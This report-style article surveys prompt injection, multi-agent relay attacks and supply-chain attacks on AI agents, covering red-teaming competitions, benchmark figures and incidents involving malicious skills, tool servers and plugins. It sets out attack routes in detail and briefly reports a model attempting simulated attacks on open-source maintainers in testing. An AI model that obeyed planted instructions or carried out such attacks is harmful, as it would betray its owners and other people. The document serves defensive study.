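# Multi-agent and supply-chain attacks in the adversarial testing of AI agents

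## AI agents, the components they install and the agents they talk to

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools. It reads text, chooses an action such as opening a file or sending an email, reads the result, and chooses again until it has finished the task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that agents keep state from one turn to the next and change their surroundings, either with tools or by messaging other agents. An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for.

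Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means attacking an AI agent with permission to find out what a hostile outsider could make it do. In the simplest test, the tester gives one agent hostile text and observes how it responds. But an attacker can also reach an agent through a component its owner installed (a supply-chain attack) or exploit its interactions with other agents (a multi-agent attack).

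### What an agent reads

A model works only from its context, the text it is given when it produces the next piece of its answer. In an agent, that text comes from many sources. The company that runs the agent writes a system prompt, and the owner types a request. A programming project often has a configuration file, such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads as standing instructions when a session starts. The context can also include memory, which is notes the agent saved in earlier sessions, and whatever the agent's tools return, such as a web page, an email or the output of a command.

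Installed components add their own text to an agent's context. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. When the agent's software connects to a server, it requests a list of the server's tools and copies the server's descriptions of them into the context. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025), a security company's blog post, pointed out that a hostile server can therefore steer a model before anyone has used any of its tools. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification states that developers should treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the protocol cannot enforce this. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) found that the specification falls short on security.

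A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* explains that the model loads a skill when the skill seems relevant, so this can happen without the owner asking for it in that session. Owners install skills and tool servers from registries, which are public sites much like those for ordinary software packages. An agent may also receive messages from peer agents. An orchestrator, which is an agent that divides a task among its peers, works largely from what they send back.

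The texts an agent reads can give conflicting instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families handle such conflicts, scoring almost 1.9 million replies. In one trial, the system prompt, the configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each asked for a different way of writing the same field names. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, even though developers train many models on an instruction hierarchy that ranks the system prompt highest and tool results lowest. When a policy placed first, in the system prompt, conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, while the gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one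 of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. The study covered only harmless conflicts about formats and file locations, and no closed commercial models. Still, if a model fails to follow the hierarchy when nobody is trying to fool it, an attacker could exploit that weakness.

### Why a model follows the wrong text

Prompt injection is text that an agent should treat as data but wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system follows that instruction.

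Web developers faced a similar problem decades ago with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and a poorly written program runs it. Parameterised queries fix this by keeping the user's input separate from the command, so the database engine can never run the input. David C argues that language models may never have such a fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens so far, and that operation treats instructions and data the same way.

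The context does carry labels. The software that assembles it marks off each message with special tokens and gives it a role, such as user or tool, and text from outside cannot contain the genuine markers. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a very small network could work out who sent each message from those markers alone. But nothing compels a model to use them. In ordinary training conversations, style indicates the role just as well, since short requests tend to come from users and structured records from tools. A model can therefore learn to rely on style and make no mistakes until somebody writes a tool result that reads like a user's message.

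In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to estimate which role it assigns to a passage. They used identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled an entire conversation about gardening as the user's. The classifiers still gave passages in the style of a model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

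Their attacks targeted models from 2025, including gpt-oss, o4-mini and the GPT-5 family. Edelman and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tool results that imitated a user's message in both style and layout. The tests used everyday tasks with calendars, email and bank accounts, and the planted requests were as harmless as the user's own. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the planted request 72.5% of the time, and every other model did so more than 95% of the time. The researchers inserted their text into the tool results unaltered, which a carefully designed tool might not allow. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitations of style helped only partly, because imitations of layout still worked.

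*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and warnings as useful engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary. OpenAI also wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) therefore advises limiting what a successful manipulation can do. It explains that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to get text in front of the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that does damage in the wrong context, such as sending data out. In a team, the source and sink can be in different agents rather than in the same one, so an owner who checks each agent separately may never see them together.

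### A software team of four agents

Suppose a small company runs an online shop and gives its programming work to four agents. An orchestrator takes the owner's request, plans the work and hands it out. A web researcher looks things up and reports back. A coder writes the code and has shell access, meaning it can run commands on the company's development machine. A reviewer reads the coder's changes and approves or rejects them. The coder has one installed skill, with instructions and a script for changing the shop's database. The orchestrator uses one third-party tool server, which gives it the shop's list of reported bugs. The owner asks the team to show prices in a second currency.

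| Attack | Where it enters | What goes wrong | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent prompt attack | A web page that the researcher opens | The researcher puts private details of the project into its next web search | The same page without the planted text |
| Supply-chain attack | The coder's skill, which someone altered at the registry | The coder runs the skill's script, which copies out passwords | A clean version of the skill |
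| Multi-agent attack | A web page that the researcher opens | The researcher reports a planted instruction as a finding, the orchestrator makes a task of it, and the coder runs it | The same page, with the researcher working alone |
| Both at once | A tool description from the tool server | The orchestrator absorbs the text and gives the coder a harmful task | A clean tool server; then the hostile one, with no coder to delegate to |

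A matched control is the same test with one thing removed. It is most useful for distinguishing the single-agent attack from the multi-agent one, since both start from a web page. The researcher agent cannot run commands, so a planted command does nothing when that agent works alone. The command reaches an agent that can act on it only after two hops, where a hop is the passing of an attack from one agent to the next.

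*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, uses a published attack of this kind as its running example. Outside content passes through honest agents to a coder or an emailer with special privileges, and each step looks proper by itself. The system was allowed to read the content, the task seems reasonable, and the coder is supposed to do as the orchestrator asks. Along the way, the system loses provenance, the record of where an instruction came from.

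A supply-chain attack arrives through a component that the agent's owner installed or relies on. A multi-agent attack is one whose success, reach or harm depends on interaction between agents. An attack can easily meet both definitions, because the first concerns how the attack gets in and the second concerns what its outcome depends on. For example, a third-party agent that joins a team of agents is both a component and a peer.

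Yang and colleagues propose testing whether an attack on a system with several agents is a multi-agent attack by cutting the link between the agents and checking whether the result changes. If it stays the same, the weakness lies in a single agent. If the attack still works but spreads less or does less damage, interaction amplified it. If the attack stops working, it depended on interaction, as when two harmless fragments become harmful only once combined. The test doesn't apply to collusion or a rigged vote, because what these attacks target exists only in a group. Yang and colleagues count two agents that share a model as separate, provided that others can address them separately and the output of one can affect the other, but they count a planner and a checker inside one agent as a single participant.

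Attackers also start with different kinds of access. Yang and colleagues distinguish outsiders who control content or services, people with a user's access, attackers who control a member agent, and attackers who control shared machinery such as the coordinator or the message router. Every attacker in the table is an outsider, and none had to break into the team of agents first.

### A supply chain that forms while the agent runs

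Attacks through suppliers are much older than AI agents. Developers of ordinary programs name the libraries they depend on in advance, and a build system can check that it fetched exactly the files they chose. An agent, however, picks up some of its dependencies while it works. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip to a conference in Berlin. It searches for hotels, reads a blog post that promises a corporate discount through an outside service, and then downloads and runs a software library that the post suggests. Nobody could have vetted that library when setting up the agent, because the agent only came across it during the task.

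Plain text can also act as code. In the coder's skill, a sentence about how to change the database has the same effect as a line of code, and inspecting only the script would miss it. Jiang and colleagues describe this as "context is code". They add that an ordinary supply chain runs one way, from supplier to user, while an agent's output can come back as input. If the coder writes a note into the company's documentation, the researcher may later read it as fact.

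The difference is one of degree, since ordinary software also fetches updates and plug-ins, and the shop's owner can pin the skill to one version. Pinning helps less with the tool server, whose answers change from call to call. The server's list of tools can also change, because the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) allows it to vary with the authorisation sent with the request. A tester who connects with a restricted account may therefore see fewer tools than the orchestrator does.

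Jiang and colleagues divide the agent's supply chain by what it delivers. The data supply chain delivers information. An attack on it may inject text into the current context, where its effect normally ends with the session, or poison something that lasts, such as saved memory or a document collection the agent consults. Persistence means that an attack's effect outlasts the session, and poisoned memory is the clearest example.

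The tool supply chain gives agents their abilities, and it can fail at three stages. During *discovery*, the agent chooses a tool, and an attacker may have written a description to attract that choice or registered a package name that models tend to make up. During *implementation*, the agent has chosen the right tool, but its code is malicious or pulls in another package that is. During *invocation*, the tool and its code are genuine, but the agent misuses them. For example, a coding agent runs the right database script with settings that an attacker suggested, which deletes real orders.

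Jiang and colleagues count anyone whose text an agent retrieves as a supplier, so under their scheme every web page containing a prompt injection is a supply-chain attack. A narrower definition, covering only components that the owner installed or relies on, is more useful to testers because an owner can vet a skill, pin its version or remove it, but cannot do any of this to the web. The narrower definition still includes saved memory and the tool server's answers, but not a stranger's page that the researcher happens to open.

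### The OWASP list of December 2025

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes lists of common security weaknesses that many companies use as checklists. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models already had a supply-chain entry, but it covered training data, models and platforms. Another entry, "excessive agency", covered systems that act through tools and plug-ins. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, recall that the group felt it had to go deeper as chatbots turned into agents. OWASP began publishing guidance on threats to agents in February 2025 and released a separate top ten for them that December. OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

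Three of the ten entries matter most here. ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers poisoned or impersonated tools, prompts, models and outside agents that an agent loads or connects to while it runs. ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, covers messages between agents that an attacker can forge, alter or replay. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a fake peer agent that copies a genuine one's description and so receives privileged instructions. ASI08, Cascading Failures, covers a single fault that spreads from agent to agent and grows. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent misclassifies ordinary traffic as an attack, and the defence agents downstream act on the false alarm and shut the network down. This can happen without an attacker, so ASI08 describes a kind of damage more than a kind of attack.

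The entries fit the two categories loosely. ASI04 covers outside agents as well as tools, so the two categories overlap within that entry. The multi-agent attack on the shop's team is harder to place because each message comes from the agent that appears to have sent it. Encryption and sender checks would let all the messages through, and only the part of ASI07 about checking what a message means would apply.

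Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an exploit of a GitHub tool server for ASI04, but no incident for ASI07 or ASI08. OWASP still offered the December 2025 edition at the start of December 2026.

### Attack success rate

Researchers mostly report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. An ASR means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted as an attempt and as a success.

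Suppose testers run the four-agent team 50 times, with an instruction planted in a page that the researcher opens in each run. The researcher passes the instruction on in 20 runs, the orchestrator turns it into a task in 15 of those 20, and the coder runs it in 10 of those 15. If success means that the coder ran the command, the ASR is 10/50, or 20%. If it means that the instruction got past the researcher, the ASR is 20/50, or 40%. Counting each agent in each run separately gives 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 failures out of 200, or 22.5%. All three figures are correct, which is one reason why results from different studies are hard to compare. The 20% figure is also the product of the rates at each step, 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.20, and a defender can use those separate rates to see which agent stops the attack most often.

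In one test, Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on an agent that had to summarise a web page, and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded a file of secrets to an outside server. Ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, which reached 26%. Two successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. If an attacker can keep trying, and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. An adaptive attacker, who sees the defender's responses and changes approach, should do better.

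A low attack success rate (ASR) can mislead without a control, because the model may also refuse the same actions when the user requests them. Edelman and colleagues ran part of AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, and planted instructions succeeded 29.7% of the time on Claude Opus 5. When the user directly asked for the same actions, many of them plainly malicious, the model carried out 28.6%, so it treated planted instructions much like the user's. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 34.8% of the actions when the user asked and 22.0% when the instructions were planted, so it distinguished the two some of the time.

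## Tests of single agents by developers and public competitions

Most published attack tests on AI agents follow the same plan. The tester takes one agent, gives it tools that work as they should, and sets it an ordinary task. The tester also plants one hostile instruction in the material the agent will read. The agent runs for a single episode, with no memory of earlier ones, and a program or another model checks for one bad outcome. For example, a tester could ask the shop's web researcher to summarize a page containing a planted instruction, then check whether the agent sent private project details to an outside address.

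This plan makes models easy to compare, because a tester can repeat the same case thousands of times on every new model. Researchers also know from these tests that the best models have become much harder to fool since 2025. But the rate of successful attacks depends heavily on who is attacking, how many attempts they get and whether they can see the results, and published tests differ on all three.

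### The 2025 competition and the ART benchmark

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The sponsors were the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports the results. Each of the 44 scenarios had an agent, simulated tools and a particular rule to break. In one, a medical assistant had to keep other patients' records private. The agents ran on 22 models, and participants couldn't see which model they were attacking. Participants got immediate feedback and competed for $171,800 in prizes, which gave them good reason to adapt their attacks.

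Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Zou and colleagues report a much higher average ASR of 12.7%, apparently because they divide successes by user sessions rather than by attempts. Participants got every model to commit every type of violation in the contest.

In a direct attack, the agent's user is the attacker, while in an indirect attack someone else hides an instruction in material the agent reads. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, where the success rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since participants chose their own attacks, but indirect attacks succeeded more often in all three categories of violation where people tried both. The result matters for newer attacks because poisoned tool descriptions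 and messages from compromised peer agents also reach the model indirectly.

Many of the winning attacks imitated a system message or the model's own private reasoning, exploiting the role confusion that Ye and colleagues later measured. Some attacks needed little tailoring. One template, with only the requested action changed, worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

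Zou and colleagues also took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on less robust ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. More capable models were not reliably safer. If the shop's owner runs the coder and the reviewer on the same model, an attack that fools one has a good chance of fooling the other.

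The researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a fixed test, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, attacks succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, the figure approached 100% for most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest.

Those scores are now out of date. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. By April 2026, the ART rate for Claude Mythos Preview was down to 0.1% for one attempt and close to zero for 100, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*,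 a set of notes on Anthropic's tests. TechFeed reported that Anthropic stopped using ART because Claude models were so close to a perfect score, and moved to a newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection (IPI). Anthropic built this benchmark with Gray Swan, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), using 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

A model that scores near-perfectly on a fixed set of attacks may resist prompt injection in general, or only attacks like those in the set. Public competitions help show which by letting people try new attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later Gray Swan contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants hijacked every model at least once,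 some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on robust models again carried over to weaker ones, but the reverse was rare.

### Attackers that learn from each refusal

Competitions like these are expensive and hard to repeat. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replaced the human attackers with language models. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, each of which gives a defending model a task and a rule and lets the attacker write part of what the defender reads. In one scenario, the defender judges a scientific paper and the attacker tries to get it accepted. The attacker has up to 15 rounds. After each failure, it sees the defender's reply and writes new text, while the defender starts every round afresh. An attack succeeds if the defender breaks the rule in any round, so the ASR here is calculated per contest, not per message.

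Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 contests. In the first round, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, it reached 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising when the contests ended.

Repetition alone could explain some of that. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14% of the time, not far below the Gemini figure. So Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had 15 attempts but no record of earlier ones won none. The experiment was small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that learning from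 refusals matters more than repetition.

In the first round, the attacker wrote new inputs for each contest, so the score isn't quite that of a fixed attack set. To approximate one, the researchers saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them three times against each model. The saved attacks worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they had first succeeded against, but in only 11.8% on the other two. Attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A developer who tests a strong new model with attacks collected from weaker ones should therefore expect few of them to work, whether or not the model is safe.

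The choice of attacker also affects the result. The three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, although this took three times as many contests.

The averages also hid large differences between tasks. Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, but in a follow-up with 60 contests per defender, Opus gave away a protected password in 30 and GPT-5.4 in 6. On the scientific paper, Gemini gave in to the attacker in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. An owner who chooses a model by its overall score could easily assign it the task it is worst at.

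The software around the model matters too. Jain and colleagues held an open competition that required every team to use the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, yet the attack success rate varied by 26.5 percentage points between teams' defences. In a separate experiment on six scenarios, they added a paragraph instructing the defender to prefer the main task over later additions that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. The paragraph stopped every attack on the paper-reviewing scenario, where the attacker relied on forged authority, but did nothing to stop the password leaks.

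Letting the defender see earlier rounds also helped, reducing the ASR from 57.4% to 31.5% in three scenarios. An agent that opens a new session for each task lacks this advantage, and an attacker who plants text on web pages can wait for the next session.

The benchmark's defenders only wrote text and had no real tools to misuse, and just one of the 21 scenarios concerned a supply chain. The attacking models sometimes refused to attack, which a determined person would not do. All three models are older than the current ones, so the percentages will become outdated quickly. The advice to test adaptively should last longer. CAISI had already given the same advice after earlier experiments on agent hijacking, and had also concluded that repeated attempts may give more realistic results.

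### What developers report for current models

Developers release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests. The table gives prompt-injection results from several 2026 cards, as TechFeed, VentureBeat and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported them. Only the two IPI rows are directly comparable, because the other rows come from different tests.

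| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, without extra safeguards | 31.5% | Not given | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | TechFeed |
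| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% on average | Not given | TechRepublic |

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test environment. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks eventually succeeded in most scenarios with a graphical interface. For Opus 4.8's browser agent, Anthropic's extra safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that the newer Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios.

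The IPI figures are also a poor guide to how often an attacker who studies each refusal would succeed, because the attacks came from a fixed collection. At 0.2% per attempt, 15 independent tries would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, but Opus 5's rate after 15 was only 2.0%. The rate was probably lower because the failures cluster in a few weak scenarios.

Some developers do test with attackers of that sort. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that learned to attack other models by playing against them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, TechRepublic reported. Indirect attacks, with instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files, code repositories or tool responses, succeeded more often, at between 2.94% and 3.77% across the three GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic uses adaptive attacks in its coding tests, where the attack success rate was 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09%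 for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute rates, VentureBeat noted.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described them as the company's most robust models so far on the IPI benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its card. All these results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026.

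A new form of attack can change the result greatly, so these figures are not the chance that an attack will work. On the IPI benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, but the model carried out more than 95% of the harmless requests that Edelman and colleagues disguised as coming from the user.

### Whether the tests cover peer agents and installed components

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card divides its work on prompt injection into external red-teaming, coding, computer use and browser use. It has no heading for a hostile peer agent or a poisoned component, though a coding test could contain one. The card also covers teams of agents, but as a test of how capably they work together.

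OpenAI's indirect tests come closer, since they include hostile tool responses. But testing responses, the data a tool sends back, doesn't cover instructions that a poisoned tool server puts in its tool descriptions or a harmful script in a poisoned skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does include supply-chain attacks, but with the model as the attacker. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, explains that outside evaluators saw the model attempt simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software. This is evidence about what Astra might do to others, but it doesn't show whether Astra would notice a poisoned skill.

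Government testers have also concentrated on single-agent hijacking. CAISI's competition used agents that worked alone on outside material. UK AISI helped judge the 2025 contest and also tested Mythos 5.2, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that testing under alignment, separately from prompt injection.

### Where the single-agent plan breaks down

A supply-chain attack breaks the usual test's assumption that the agent's tools are trustworthy. In that test, an uncompromised tool returns a hostile web page, and the model has to recognise that the page has no authority. But a skill contains instructions that the owner chose to install, so the model has good reason to follow them. If the shop's coder runs a skill's script and the script copies out passwords, the model may never see the hostile part, and its resistance to prompt injection makes no difference. *DecodingTrust-Agent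 Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did poison components in tests of individual agents. It found that attacks through skills and tools succeeded more often than attacks through the surrounding environment, so a test with trusted tools leaves out the more effective route.

Limiting a test to one episode is a problem here too, because a tool server can work properly on the day of the test and become malicious a month later.

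Testing a single agent isn't enough to rule out a multi-agent attack. If a tester examines the shop's team one agent at a time, the researcher passes because it can't run the planted command, and the coder passes because the tester gives it a clean task. A tester who checks only one outcome may also miss harm that appears in another agent. If an attacker splits an instruction into harmless fragments for different agents, the tester has no single hostile input to plant.

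Even a perfect injection score for the coder would not show that the shop is safe, because in the full team the planted instruction reaches the coder as a request from the orchestrator. The shop's protection then depends on the coder refusing a harmful request from a legitimate source, which is a separate property from resisting injection. For example, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but in coding and computer-use tests without its usual safeguards, Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated.

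## Incidents and registry counts: supply-chain attacks on deployed agents

Most publicly known attacks on deployed agents came through something the owner had installed, a route that tests of single agents mostly leave out. Some were crimes, and others were demonstrations by security researchers, many of whom work for companies that sell protection against such attacks.

Sorting the cases by when the component became malicious is useful because a registry or owner usually inspects a component once, before installation. That inspection can catch a skill that was malicious from the start, but not one that changes later or sends the agent to a web page that is rewritten after the inspection.

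### Skills that were malicious from the start

OpenClaw is a personal AI agent whose users install skills from a public registry, ClawHub. The security company Snyk found that publishing a skill there required only a file of instructions and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review. An installed skill had the same access as the agent to the command line, files, stored passwords and messaging accounts.

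*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, in which criminals placed large numbers of malicious skills on a marketplace. The skills contained instructions that made agents fetch and run a program for stealing passwords, wallets and SSH keys. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills around that time. It noted that legitimate skills also often begin with setup steps, such as downloading a program or pasting in a command, so a hostile setup step looks normal.

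Some skills also make changes that may remain after the skill is deleted. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes five techniques the service saw in real skills, including changes to what the agent will do the next time it starts.

VirusTotal responded by extending its scanner to OpenClaw skills, but the clean-up was slow. When Snyk published its full count on 5 February 2026, at least eight skills it had confirmed as malicious were still on ClawHub. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a snapshot from June and still found copies of clawhub1, a skill already reported as malicious, in another collection on GitHub.

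### A genuine extension with tampered copies

On 29 October 2026, an attacker put malicious copies of the editor extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the cache that serves downloads for the code editor Cursor's extension marketplace. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker used a stolen credential to place them there directly. The marketplace's source, Open VSX, never held the malicious copies, so inspecting the extension there would not have revealed the attack.

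The break-in began with records of what coding agents had done. Cursor had shared some of these records with a supplier, Fireworks, which exposed the access key. A few still contained passwords and other credentials, which the attacker used to reach Cursor's internal tools and eventually the marketplace.

The malicious code ran as an ordinary program inside the editor and did not involve Claude Code itself. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code collected details about the machine and tried to set up a lasting back door for remote login. The main step failed on most machines, partly because of errors in the attacker's code. The extension still left behind the attacker's key and some background scripts, so uninstalling it may not be enough. Cursor removed the copies after about 11 hours, rebuilt the marketplace and released clean-up scripts.

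### Updates that turned a working component hostile

The postmark-mcp tool server, which let agents send email, is an early example of a trusted component that became malicious. The security company Koi reported in September 2025 that the package had worked properly for 15 versions before an update made it secretly copy every email to its developer. The agent still used the tool correctly and its messages went out, and nothing the model read revealed the extra copy. The developer then withdrew the package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, but this did not stop installations that were already running.

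Attackers later did the same with skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports an August 2026 investigation by Zenity Labs into skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers had cloned existing skills under similar names, left the clones harmless while they gathered installs, and then added instructions for agents to collect cloud passwords, database credentials, SSH keys and other secrets, package them and send them to the attackers. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it by hand. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for future attacks.

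Reading a component's public source code doesn't always reveal malicious code in the version people install. The npm package codexui-android let users remotely control Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Dataconomy reports that about a month after its release, the package began sending users' Codex login tokens to an attacker. The malicious code was in the installed version but not in the GitHub repository, and the package was still available when researchers at Aikido Security disclosed the theft.

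### Instructions that the agent fetches at run time

In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated that a skill can become dangerous without anyone changing it. AIR presented its skill as a way to build landing pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR got the skill accepted into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars, then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. For installation steps, the skill referred the agent to a documentation page on an AIR-owned domain that sounded like Google's.

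During review, that address led to the genuine documentation. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, but the scanners examined only the files in the package, not the page at that address. After people had installed the skill, AIR rewrote the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have used whatever access the agent had.

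*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's acceptance and review on GitHub and reports that the file was still online three months after AIR's report. Hoppe notes that a careful developer might write the same instructions for any new tool. Only the web address was wrong, and a reviewer who didn't know where Google hosts Stitch could easily miss it. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after review.

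An instruction file can put agents at risk even when its author is honest, and reviewing it for malicious intent won't remove that risk. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a September 2026 demonstration involving a file from a real software vendor, Clerk. The file contained a command that relied on an unregistered package name, so anyone who later registered that name could choose what code the agents ran.

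### A version check that checked too little

The usual defence against later changes to a component is to pin it, which means accepting only the exact version that somebody reviewed. In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell, which defeated the pinning of plugins in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Plugins are packages that can combine skills, commands and tool servers. Trent explains that the agents looked up the pinned version but never verified that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that the pinned version had installed successfully.

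Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless plugin with a malicious one without the owner doing anything. AIR built working exploits in May, reported the flaw in June and made it public in September. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot by the time of disclosure, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of patching it. Trent describes only AIR's own exploits and mentions no criminal use.

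Red Hat (2026) warned in August about plugin updates with no pinned version and no content hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. One malicious change then reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. Red Hat also noted that trust passes from each component to the next. A skill can call a command, which calls a script, which calls a tool server, although the owner agreed only to the first installation.

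Plugin4Shell means that a pinned version in a settings file is weak evidence of which code an agent will install. A better test is to change the code behind the pin and see whether the agent installs the changed code.

### Planted instruction files

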